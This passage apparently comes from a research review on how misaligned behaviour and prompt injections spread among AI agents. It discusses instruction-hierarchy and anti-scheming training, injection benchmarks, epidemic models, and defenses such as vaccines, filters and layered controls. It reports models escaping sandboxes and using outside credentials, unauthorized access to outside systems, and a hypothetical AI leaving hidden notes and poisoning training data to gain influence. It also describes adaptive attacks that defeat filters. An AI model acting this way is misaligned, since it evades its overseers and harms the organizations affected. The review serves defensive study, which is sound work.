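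Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested a version of the method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a specification that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions, which is close to p, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

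Instruction-hierarchy training aims at q. It teaches a model to rank instructions by where they come from: the system prompt first, then the application developer, then the user, and last the output of tools, which includes web pages and files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the policy as a procedure that starts from all possible responses and goes down the ranks. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses still allowed when the model reaches rank i, and let Cᵢ be the set that the instruction at that rank permits. Then

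Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it.

To train this behavior, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a low-ranking message is meant to make the model break it. A short computer program checks each response, so the model has little opportunity to earn reward by fooling a judge. Some tasks only look forbidden, and the model loses reward if it refuses them. Without those tasks, the trained model refused harmless requests much more often.

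The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a 2025 model, in this way. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety specification in the system prompt, the training reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training tasks had not covered those kinds of harm. The trained model did slightly worse in general conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

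Two features of the hierarchy limit its use against other agents. Under the formula, another agent's harmful plan gets through if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking message, so much depends on what the system prompt covers. The hierarchy also has no rank for other agents, and the software decides which rank their messages get. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, messages from other agents normally arrived through the user prompt, so a model trained on the hierarchy would presumably give them a user's authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy past the three or four levels of earlier methods, which would leave room for a separate rank for other agents.

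In adversarial training, the developer lets an attacker search for inputs that defeat the model, then trains the model on what the attacker finds. Guo and colleagues combined this method with the hierarchy, using a language model without safety guardrails as the attacker. The attacker proposed a low-ranking message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, until it ran out of tries. They then trained GPT-5-Mini to resist the final message and repeated the process. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, but its attacks became harder to resist because it was testing them against an improving model.

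The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44% before training. Attackers who could adapt did better. The researchers paid 127 people to break the models on similar tasks, offering a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% with the trained model, averaging 52. In a separate test, the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to improve an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. A fixed model evidently becomes more vulnerable as attackers learn, so developers would have to keep training it.

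The same experiments provide some support for favoring training over added safeguards. Several safeguards, such as repeating the important instruction or having a second model rewrite the answer, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, they improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. But a monitor that checked each response for violations still cut the human attackers' success from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks, and it slowed the improving attacker.

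### Prompt-injection figures from recent system cards

Resistance to prompt injection is the closest thing to a regularly published measurement of q. The figures mean little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a late-2025 baseline, measured with strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers two later Claude models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison of developers' models on an indirect-injection benchmark, also from Gray Swan.

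| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
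| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.6% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |

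Later models have kept up this progress. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Small models are also improving. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, but it was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface. Cheap models matter because operators are likely to use them to run large numbers of agents.

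An attack success rate of zero depends as much on the test as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in one coding test, but in another, an adaptive attacker succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, on 7% of single attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also scored zero across 129 browser scenarios, though harder attacks may well raise that figure. Progress has also been uneven. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes an outside analysis of the Mythos 5 system card, which found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The analysis also found that Anthropic had placed this result beneath a reassuring headline. However, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark that Schneier quotes.

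### Why seeds and adoption are separate targets

Suppose an agent could hide a mistake by deleting a log. It may think of this itself or read the suggestion in another agent's note, but either way it must decide whether to do it. Training that makes the model unwilling to delete the log lowers both p and q. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* applies similar reasoning to honesty and firm rules, which some researchers propose training into models to prevent scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). The same traits could keep scheming from spreading between instances. The post adds that an aligned model may still become misaligned through its memory after deployment.

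The two kinds of failure arise in different situations, though. An agent that deviates on its own has usually been tempted to by its task, for instance when it can finish only by breaking a rule. An agent that adopts someone else's plan has misjudged a text or its author. Training a model to judge conflicting instructions therefore gives it little practice in resisting temptation, and vice versa.

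Claude Mythos 5 shows that the same model can evidently have a low q in one test and a high p in another. Only Opus 5 did better on the indirect-injection benchmark. But Anthropic also ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios with no attacker, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the models could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios.

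Similarly, Sonnet 5 showed less self-initiated risky behavior than its predecessor, but Anthropic found it slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Opus 5.5 resists instructions hidden in what it reads, but it refused malicious user requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested as an agent. This could help self-propagating content spread where an agent's software presents other agents' messages as user messages.

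Developers can bring p down quickly when they work on it. Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a similar decline in Anthropic's Siren evaluation of November 2026, which used routine tasks, from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Both tests used artificial conditions, so the rates do not estimate p in ordinary work. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than earlier models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict.

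Models with extensive alignment training have started harm outside the laboratory too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after incidents of this kind. It is hard to maintain that current training already yields agents that never start harm, so the claim has to be about what training could achieve.

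### Objections to the premises

Content can sometimes spread without an agent's agreement. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention earlier attacks that spread through a shared memory whose software stored incoming text word for word, so the attacker didn't have to persuade any agent to copy it. They also cite a study in which agents picked up a preference for certain animals from harmless conversations that contained specially selected words. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little if the model never notices a request. The first premise still holds for most harm, since a poisoned text in a shared memory usually does damage only when an agent acts on it. But a well-trained agent can still relay harmful content, because it may quote or file a text that it would never obey.

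Training is also very uneven across developers. In the comparison Schneier quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The gap may be larger among open-source models. The gravity-weighting paper cites a 2025 benchmark where these models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

Defenders of alignment training can answer that not every agent has to be resistant. If a share r of all contacts are with fully resistant agents, and agents mix evenly, the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀(1 − r), which is below 1 once r exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. Content with an R₀ of 3 among susceptible agents would not spread widely if more than two thirds of contacts were with resistant ones. Herd immunity in vaccination works the same way, so good training by a few large developers could also protect agents built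 by other developers. The argument depends heavily on even mixing, however. If a company runs all its agents on one susceptible model, r is zero for their contacts with each other.

Open-weight models create a further difficulty, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. An attacker also needs only one willing model. When Claude models refused to write self-spreading texts for Papadopoulos and colleagues, the researchers switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model that seldom refused. Such refusals matter less when the recipients are well trained, since attackers could always write harmful texts by hand and what matters is whether the recipients adopt them. But an agent running on a model stripped of its refusals can keep introducing harmful texts, and a network with many such agents can sustain an outbreak that no developer's training could prevent. An agent on an open network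 also cannot easily tell what model it is talking to.

Even a very small failure rate adds up across a large population. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. But in the epidemic model, a successful attack needn't lead to an outbreak. Suppose each infected agent makes 15 attempts on every agent it meets, and q, the chance that it infects that agent, is 2.0%. It would then have to meet 50 others before it recovers for R₀ to reach 1. If q were 20%, it would only have to meet five. A developer that can't prevent every initial infection might still train q low enough for each one to die out.

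This answer uses an average over many attacks, but self-propagating content is whatever text happened to work. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts, but only 63% did. Success must therefore have been concentrated in certain situations, while repeated attacks failed in others. A text that has already worked on one agent is much more likely than the average attack to work on another copy of the same model doing similar work, as the texts selected for spreading in the chain experiments did.

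Training can make such texts hard to find, and for some models even a long search has found none. Once someone finds one, the developer can train against it and protect every updated copy of the model. But retraining and testing a model takes much longer than the few hours that OpenAI's agents needed to gather on their message board. The developers don't expect training to be enough. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to Exame, Anthropic tells users of its managed agents that model behavior is not a security control and that they should restrict which network destinations an agent can reach.

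## The case for separate defenses against spread

Training makes harmful behavior rarer, but in a large population some agents will still go wrong, and the damage then depends on how many others follow. Wu and colleagues argue from the epidemic model that making first failures rarer does not, by itself, limit how many agents follow each one. In the May 2025 Redwood Research post on memetic spread, Alex Mallen worried instead that persistent memory could gradually change a model that behaved well when its developer audited it. The argument from the epidemic model requires little beyond arithmetic, while Mallen's depends on claims about the values of AI agents that were speculative in 2025 and partly still are.

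### Fewer seeds, same reproduction number

The seed probability p doesn't appear in the formula for the reproduction number, so improving p alone doesn't change that number.

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real system. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions a month and p is one in a million. The chance of at least one seed in a month is then about 63%. If better training cuts p to one in a hundred million, the chance falls to about 1%. Suppose also that an affected agent exposes 10 others to its plan before it recovers, and each has a 40% chance of adopting it. The reproduction number is 10 × 0.4 = 4 both before and after the training. The company will have outbreaks much less often, but they will be as large as before.

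An adoption rate of 40% isn't extreme, at least for a convincingly presented plan. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the most resistant of four models carried out 40% of the half-finished harmful actions it inherited.

Suppose the company leaves p at one in a million, halves the contacts to 5 and lowers adoption to 15%. The reproduction number is then 0.75, and one seed leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 affected agents, counting the seed. Neither change would have been enough alone, since halving the contacts gives 5 × 0.4 = 2 and lowering adoption gives 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, both above 1. This is a fairly strong reason to work on the network and the agents together, because neither measure then has to be very effective.

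A reproduction number below 1 still allows some spread. If an agent exposes d others and each independently adopts the content with probability q, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − (1 − q)^d. This chance is over 99% with the original values and still about 56% with 5 contacts and 15% adoption, so the company should expect small clusters, most of which die out quickly.

If the company doesn't limit contact between agents, training has to stop the spread by itself. With a reproduction number of 4 and random mixing, herd immunity requires more than 75% of agents to be fully resistant. Partial resistance raises that share, as it does with imperfect vaccines. If resistant agents still adopt the content a fifth as often as others, their share has to exceed 0.75/0.8, or about 94%. If they adopt it more than a quarter as often, the content can keep spreading even if every agent is partially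 resistant.

A very low p is also hard to verify. Three of the four models in the main comparison by Wu and colleagues took no harmful action in 20 ordinary tasks each. The researchers point out that 20 tasks without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, under conditions close to real use. A few dozen trials are enough to detect an adoption rate of 40%. A developer can therefore check much more easily whether a given text spreads than whether any agent will ever start something harmful, though such checks don't cover texts that nobody has thought to test.

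### How much fewer seeds still help

This argument has limits, because expected harm depends on the number of seeds as well as on how far each one spreads. Suppose the company in the example has 10,000 agents, and an outbreak with a reproduction number of 4 reaches nearly all of them. With no improvements, there is a 63% chance of such an outbreak in a month, so the expected number of agents affected is about 6,300. The hundredfold cut in p alone lowers this number to about 100. The cuts in contacts and adoption alone lower it to about 4, and both improvements together lower it to 0.04.

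With 100 agents, however, the cut in p helps more. It leaves an expected 1 affected agent, compared with up to 4 for the cuts in spread. The two are about equal at 400 agents. Defenses against spread are therefore most useful in large, well-connected populations, and a firm with a few dozen agents might get more from choosing a better-trained model. But the crossover point depends entirely on the assumed size of each improvement, and nobody knows what either would cost.

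A lower p may also only delay the first seed. At one in a hundred million, the chance of at least one seed climbs back to 63% after a hundred months, or after a single month if the company runs a hundred times as many decisions. Expected numbers can also mislead because the harm may grow faster than the number of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared credentials and divided the work. A hundred separate groups of seven would probably have achieved much less than the 700 did together.

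However, the example understates what training could do, because it holds adoption fixed while p falls. If better training also brought adoption below 10%, the reproduction number would fall below 1 even with all ten contacts. The epidemic model therefore supports adding other defenses to training, but not reducing training. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring each defense's contribution in matched runs with training only, isolation only, both and neither.

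When attackers supply the seeds, repeated attempts can bring the chance of a seed close to 100%, however well the agents behave on their own work. Attackers can plant seeds in an agent's persistent memory in several ways. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting when an agent's memory has changed its behavior, cites attacks that planted lasting memories through a single tool call or through web content the agent read, and others in which the planted text lay dormant until a later session. Only lower adoption, fewer contacts and faster recovery limit the damage from such attacks. Training still helps if it teaches agents to resist what they read, but improving their behavior on ordinary tasks doesn't help against these attacks.

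### Values that change through memory

In the epidemic model, a reset returns a session to a clean state, but Mallen is concerned with what outlasts the session. Mallen's post uses "memetic spread" to mean that an initially rare disposition becomes more common or stronger because instances of a model pass it on through long-term memory.

The argument starts from the expectation that developers will give agents long-term memory because it is useful. An agent that has spent months on a large codebase needs to know what earlier instances decided and why. This memory might take the form of stored text or numerical vectors, shared code and chat channels, or frequent retraining on recent work. Mallen distinguishes these from the notes an agent keeps within one task.

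The next premise is that even a mostly well-behaved model will occasionally adopt a long-term goal of its own in some unusual context. Most odd values that appear this way should disappear when the session ends. But an instance with the goal of gaining long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share its values, unlike one whose only goal is to finish its task. Values that favor gaining influence are therefore more likely than others to end up in memory, and many of them are dangerous.

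Mallen gives the example of an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note, in a form humans can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Over many rounds, the concern could become strong enough to motivate taking power from the developer, for instance by secretly poisoning the training data of future models. Mallen expects deliberate spread to be harder to stop than accidental spread, because the agents would be trying to get around the developer's defenses.

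Audits before release would probably miss the problem. The model might scheme rarely or never at that point, and it might start scheming more only after far more activity than any audit can practically simulate. Even if testers wrote an artificial memory store as large as a real one, they could not easily reproduce its history, in which each entry influenced what later instances wrote and kept.

Parts of this argument are older. Mallen names Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* as perhaps the closest predecessor, and also mentions *Machines vs Memes*, a write-up from the training program AI Safety Camp. Another early statement, the post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale*, combines persistence with the arithmetic of rare failures. It describes a system that misbehaves in one output out of 100,000. In one in 100,000 of those cases, the model keeps misbehaving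 in the same way when it reads the output back. This happens once in 10 billion runs, so a billion tests before release would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. At 10 billion runs a day, it would happen about once a day. In the post's scenario, one of these loops eventually generates the idea of starting copies of itself.

The post's numbers are invented. One commenter objected that every copy uses computing time that somebody pays for, so a company would notice its budget disappearing and shut the copies down. Another replied that this might not happen if the copies also kept doing useful work. In the epidemic model, they disagree about the recovery rate, which would stay low if the content left agents productive.

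### Mallen's countermeasures

Unlike a model that was badly misaligned from the start, a model that picks up bad values through memetic spread is mostly trustworthy at first, and the developer can nearly always restore it to that state. Mallen therefore suggests having the model help write artificial memory stores containing bad values, to test whether those values spread, and having it regularly inspect the real memory. However, the model may not report content it has come to agree with. Developers could also look for memory entries that agents suddenly refer to much more often, or entries that cause suspicious changes in the behavior of agents that read them.

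Developers could also repeat the audits during deployment, though the staff needed may already be busy with the next model. Another option is to have a copy of the model monitor the agents without access to their memory. Whatever had changed the agents through memory could not change the monitor that way, but the monitor might miss a bad action because it lacked context. Mallen thought that using the model's help, repeating audits and running such a monitor could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability.

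Other proposals interfere more with the memory's usefulness. A developer could maintain several independent memory stores, run some instances with no memory, or delete the memory from time to time. In the epidemic model, the first two limit how far an infection can spread, and deletion clears it from the memory. Keeping the memory in readable text would make it easier to inspect, but text may be less efficient than other formats, and agents might find ways to hide meaning in ordinary prose.

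Mallen also expected existing safety work to help, although most of it targets a different problem. Researchers in AI control, for example, design safeguards on the assumption that the deployed model is trying to defeat them. Safeguards that work against such a model should also work against an agent that turns hostile during deployment, because that agent is easier to defend against than one that was hostile all along.

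### Does deployment favor dangerous values?

Mallen called the risk speculative, acknowledging that there were no clear examples and that nobody knew which form of memory would carry the values. Research on countermeasures would therefore probably be more productive once models made better use of long-term memory. Experiments on 2025 models might have studied something quite unlike the eventual problem. But some questions of method seemed worth settling early, such as how to build a test model that schemes only occasionally and in a natural way.

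A commenter on the Redwood Research post doubted the premise about influence-seeking values. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning runs a model through a great many trials and puts strong pressure on its behavior, while selection among notes in a text memory should be weaker and more benign. If training has not produced power-seeking values, then, memory is unlikely to. Selection over long periods also has few rounds, since a memory that helps only on six-month projects is tested about twice a year, and memories that help sooner should outcompete it. The commenter expected the near-term problem to be the spread of faults already visible in training, such as sloppy work and cheating.

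A reply defended the post by contrasting deployment with training. A training exercise leaves almost nothing behind, so an agent has little reason to think about what later instances will do. In deployment, later instances continue the same project, so an agent that wants the project to succeed has a reason to protect its aims from change. An ambitious task could also produce an ambitious aim without selection. The commenter agreed that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but doubted that even a determined search would find a text memory that turned current models into schemers.

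### Evidence from 2026

The premise about memory has held up best. *DriftGuard* describes persistent memory as a standard component of production agents, including coding assistants, web-browsing agents and personal assistants.

There is also good evidence that stored text changes behavior where it shouldn't. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a concern with cost, and then set them tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. The models chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower. The preferences they tested are also very different from a desire for influence.

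Evidence of gradual change is more limited. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. A monitor that judges one action at a time would miss it. But the survey's figure of about 1,000 interactions before behavior diverges substantially comes from simulations and is given only as an order of magnitude.

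A real case involves shorter-term memory. When a session grows too long, the software may replace its history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, a 2026 post by a research fellow working with the UK AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test at the institute in which an agent's misaligned goals survived several compactions. The summaries may have carried false assumptions forward. A goal can therefore outlast the context in which it arose, but these goals did so within one long task, which Mallen would count as working memory.

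*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the proposed mechanism, covering 20 scenarios and 11 models. In a first session, the system prompt gives an agent a harmful goal it can't achieve. The agent also has a tool for leaving notes that survive a reset, and the tool's description doesn't mention passing on goals. In a second session, an agent without that prompt receives the notes and an unrelated task, such as saving changes to code, in a setting where the harmful action is possible. The researchers check whether the first agent records its goal and whether the second acts on it. They conclude in the paper's subtitle that auditing or disabling memory is not enough, which would weaken some of Mallen's proposals. Because the goal comes from a prompt, the experiment can't show how often a well-trained agent would acquire a harmful goal on its own.

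The evidence on selection is mixed. In longer runs of their chain experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that planted texts adapted under selection pressure, as the argument requires. In their coding teams, AI welfare, the cause in Mallen's example, also entered agents' memory. One agent running on GPT-5.4 finished with a note proposing that machines have a right to protection against arbitrary erasure of their memory. But the cause tended to weaken along the chains rather than grow as it does in Mallen's example.

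The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what the commenter expected than to Mallen's example, because it grew out of a shared project to cheat on a test. Defenses against the spread of content can evidently be justified even when the content doesn't carry a desire for power. If the agents did learn in training to look for one another, the attack is also relevant to the possibility that retraining acts as memory. None of this evidence includes a deployed model that passed its audits, developed influence-seeking values on its own and spread them through memory.

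If such values do spread as text, they have to pass through something people could inspect, such as a memory file, a summary, a shared repository or a message. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* gives this as a reason to think inherited misalignment may be easier to deal with than misalignment from training. It adds that developers don't monitor all of these channels and probably won't, because doing so would be expensive and create privacy and security problems.

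## Warning agents, filtering messages and tracking their origin

An operator who can't retrain a model can still warn it about harmful messages, filter messages before it reads them, or restrict what a message from a given source can cause it to do. Some of these defenses work only if the model correctly judges what it reads. Others use ordinary software to apply a fixed rule, which holds even if a message fools the model, but only for the actions and channels the rule covers.

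### Warnings and memory vaccines

The easiest defense to add is a paragraph in the system prompt that tells the agent what to watch for. Such a paragraph stopped harmful actions from spreading in the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. An operator can also give the agent an invented memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, call this a vaccine and compare it with written safety instructions.

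The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. A manager agent received a normal research goal and began assigning work. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, picked at random. They excluded the manager, which had too much authority, and the agent controlling the laboratory robot, which would probably have obeyed without spreading the instruction. A run ended when an agent ordered the robot to start a reaction that would cause an explosion, when the agents stopped exchanging messages, or when they reached a message limit. The researchers did 36 runs for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions, 900 in all.

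Both the instructions and the vaccines came in two versions. The passive version had agents distrust or refuse malicious messages, and the active version also had them work against the spread, for instance by alerting colleagues. Neither version mentioned the attack under test. The vaccines used unrelated episodes, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. To measure the cost, the researchers took 30 agents with ordinary message histories and gave them six harmless but unusual instructions. The averages across the five models were:

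| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Unusual but harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut the share of runs that ended in an explosion from 23.3% to 10.0%. Its advantage over the written instructions in preventing explosions is within the margin of error, but its advantage in preserving cooperation is larger than that margin. The paper's abstract describes a general tension between security and collaboration, but in its results only the written instructions reduced cooperation. The effect is clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It never caused an explosion with either kind of instruction, but the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive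 instructions and 16.7% with active ones. A passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, and cooperation stayed at 91.7%.

One likely reason is that an example shows the model what counts as suspicious, while a general order to beware of suspicious messages leaves the model to decide. The warning in the chain experiments was more specific, since it described requests to do something and pass it on, so it may interfere less with legitimate requests than a general warning does. An operator should still measure this interference, because agents that work together often have good reasons to ask each other to pass something on.

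The laboratory study measures spread only indirectly. A run in which the agents stopped talking counts as a success, which favors any defense that makes agents uncooperative. But the defenses also reduced the number of messages that compromised agents sent. In one run with active vaccines, the first target was compromised, but its message made the other agents suspicious, and they warned each other and contained the attack. The models date from 2024, and the attacks were simple and not adapted to the defenses. Results also varied by model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, and GPT-3.5 Turbo caused more explosions with written instructions than without them, though 36 runs are few enough that chance may explain some of this variation.

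Warnings and vaccines add little overhead, since they only take up some space in the context. They depend entirely on the model's judgment, so if a message gets the model to treat the warning as irrelevant, nothing else in this defense stops the message.

### Filtering what agents read

*LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a model's failure to separate commands from the material it is supposed to work on. Sanitization is meant to restore that boundary before the model reads the text.

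A classifier, usually a small language model trained on harmless texts and known attacks, scores each incoming text and blocks those that score as unsafe. Marking surrounds or interleaves the text with special symbols, and the system prompt identifies marked text as data that contains no instructions. A related method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. In paraphrasing, another model rewords the text to try to remove any planted instructions. A stripping filter removes only what looks like an instruction, either when a tool returns its output or when an agent saves something to memory.

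Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, give an example that shows what such filters are up against. A compliance agent reads the output of a tool, in which someone has planted an instruction to approve every request. The agent then sends an approval to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, which forwards the approval without checking it. Suppose the operator had put a filter at each point along the way:

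1. A classifier scans the tool's output. It catches crude attacks, but it can miss an instruction that reads like an ordinary office procedure.
2. Software marks the output as data. The compliance agent can see the marking, but it still has to choose to respect it.
3. A second model paraphrases the output. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it may keep the instruction as well, and the paraphrasing model is itself exposed to the planted text.
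4. A filter checks the compliance agent's message to the orchestrator. The message no longer contains an instruction, only a false statement that a request has passed review, so there is nothing to strip.
5. Another filter checks what the compliance agent saves to memory. If the agent has recorded that it may approve such requests, the entry looks like normal experience, and a later session will read it as the agent's own note.

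The fourth step is the hardest to fix with better filters, because harmful content can change from a command into an apparent fact as it passes between agents. Checking a fact requires information from outside the text.

Paraphrasing might do more against spread than against a single attack. In the chain experiments, ideologies often became milder as agents restated them, so rewriting every message between agents could weaken content that depends on its exact wording. It would probably not weaken a plan that is useful in any wording, like the ones that OpenAI's agents shared on their message board. Rewriting would also garble the code, figures and file names that agents need to exchange exactly.

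### Attackers who adapt

Developers of filters have mostly tested them on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could adapt to each one. Their automated attackers repeatedly wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

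Against marking and against repetition of the user's request, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised the success rate to over 95%. Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful or openly try to override the user, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many harmless texts. The search against the classifiers used their confidence scores, which a real attacker often can't see. But human participants, who had less information, also produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers under the strictest setting.

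Another defense, MELON, runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarize what its tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool output and not from the user. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they knew.

These results do not favor training over filtering. Attacks on one of the trained defenses had a reported success rate of 2%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. That defense had been trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues think training makes a model robust only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks during training. The problem persists in newer models. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5.

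Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers. Their effect on spread depends on the share of exposures they stop. A filter lowers the reproduction number the same way fully resistant agents do in herd immunity, so one that catches a text one time in ten would only reduce it from 4 to 3.6.

A network usually runs the same filter everywhere, so a text that gets past it once will probably get past every other copy, as long as agents pass the text on unchanged. Using different filters at different points would make attacks harder, but combining several filters did not stop the attacks that Nasr and colleagues tried. However, their study covers single agents, where an attacker can test a text many times against the target. An attacker trying to reach an agent deep inside a company may get no feedback from it, so success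 rates against inner agents could be much lower.

### Layered controls between agents

Paul and Nandy presented their study at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They built a system of six agents, including a compliance agent and an orchestrator, and attacked it in 14 ways. The attacks used user input, tool outputs, messages between agents or manipulation of the orchestrator. Adding four controls at the boundaries between agents lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2%.

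Sanitizing everything that crossed a boundary reduced successful injection through tool outputs by 78%. Signing messages and recording where their content came from reduced injection between agents by 91%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated every way for an agent to gain extra privileges. A monitor that learned normal message patterns detected 84% of attempts to set off a cascade through the orchestrator.

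Limiting tools is the only one of these controls that clearly works whatever the model decides, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. It reduces flexibility, since an agent with an unexpected need has to ask another agent or a person. Sanitization evidently still lets many injections through. Injection through tool outputs had a 43% success rate, so a 78% reduction from sanitization would still leave about 9%. Guardrails written into the system prompts were also weak in this system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that 67% of the agents still exceeded their permitted scope in at least one test.

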